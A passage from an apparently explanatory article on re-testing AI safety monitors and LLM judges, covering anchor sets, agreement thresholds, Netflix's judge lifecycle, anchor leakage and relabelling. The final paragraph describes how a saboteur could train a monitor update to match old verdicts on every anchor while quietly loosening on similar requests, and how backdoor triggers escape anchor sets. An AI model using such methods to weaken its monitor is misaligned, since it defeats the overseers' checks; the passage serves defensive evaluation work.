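6. **Decide when to test again.** Triggers should include any change to the monitor, an alarm from the anchors, falling accuracy on fresh labels and a fixed date. A probe also needs a new test whenever the monitored model changes.

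Running both versions side by side can take longer than developers might expect. Suppose the chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful and six concern fraud. If version 2 misses a fifth of the fraud requests that version 1 catches, it loses about one catch a day. Ten losses with no gains would reach the 0.0025 threshold, which would take more than a week. Anchors are faster because they contain far more harmful requests than ordinary traffic.

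Netflix used a comparable routine for judges that check its short explanations of why it recommends a title. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how people labelled about 300 explanations a week, with at least three people for each. The sample covered explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or failed, and included extra examples about new titles. The judge had to meet the condition

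judge's score ≥ average human score − 2 × standard deviation of the human scores

where each score measures agreement with the majority label. An alarm leads to new scoring rules, which a person must approve before they go live, and Netflix keeps the old rules in case it needs to return to them.

A standard based on human disagreement avoids penalising a judge for cases that people also find hard, but it becomes looser when people disagree more. If annotators average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the judge must score at least 0.82. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.08, the judge needs only 0.74. For a safety monitor, it would be sensible to add a fixed minimum.

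The judges stayed above the limit throughout a five-week trial, so nobody has seen how the response to an alarm works in practice. The weekly reviews still revealed recurring mistakes that hardly affected the scores, such as poor comparisons between stand-up comedy specials from different cultures.

AI laboratories have published some results from their own checks, such as the 85% fall in transfers after Anthropic's August biology update and the share of overreaching actions that OpenAI's Auto-review denied. These totals are useful, but they can hide a serious loss in one category, as the fraud example shows. Gains and losses by category would be more informative, although publishing them for biology could show attackers where the monitor is weak. A laboratory could give those figures to an outside auditor instead.

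### Leaked, outdated and recognised anchors

Anchors stop working if they leak into the training data, because the monitor can then learn the right answers for those items without improving on others. Netflix adds its weekly labelled samples to the data it uses to tune its judges. This is a good use of expensive labels, but those samples can no longer independently test the next version. A developer should decide whether to use a label for tuning or testing before anyone sees the monitor's result.

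Keeping the anchors with a separate team makes leaks less likely, and that team can also check for leaks by writing new requests of similar difficulty and comparing the monitor's results on the old and new sets. If version 2 catches 95% of the old anchors but only 80% of the new requests, while version 1 does equally well on both, the old anchors have probably leaked.

Anchors also become outdated. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules, some requests that the old rules treated as harmful presumably became acceptable, and a classifier that followed the new rules would seem to make mistakes when scored against the old labels. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. The developer should do this between releases and have the current monitor score the new set before anything else changes. If it replaces the anchors and the monitor together, it can't tell which one changed the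 results.

A model may also recognise an anchor from its original training data. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 could identify 29% of their research proposals, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. The difference between the two versions' scores was 0.155 standard deviations larger for proposals that Qwen 3.6 recognised. Recognition may not be the cause, since those proposals were also older and had better reviews, but unpublished anchors are still safer.

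An anchor set can't reveal a backdoor if none of its anchors contain the trigger. A saboteur who has seen the anchors can do more damage without a trigger, by training version 2 to repeat version 1's verdict on every anchor while being more lenient on similar requests. The counts of gains and losses would then both be zero. A legitimate update that changes 3.5% of verdicts would almost never leave the verdicts on all 1,000 anchors unchanged, so the developer should investigate a perfect match as well as a large loss.
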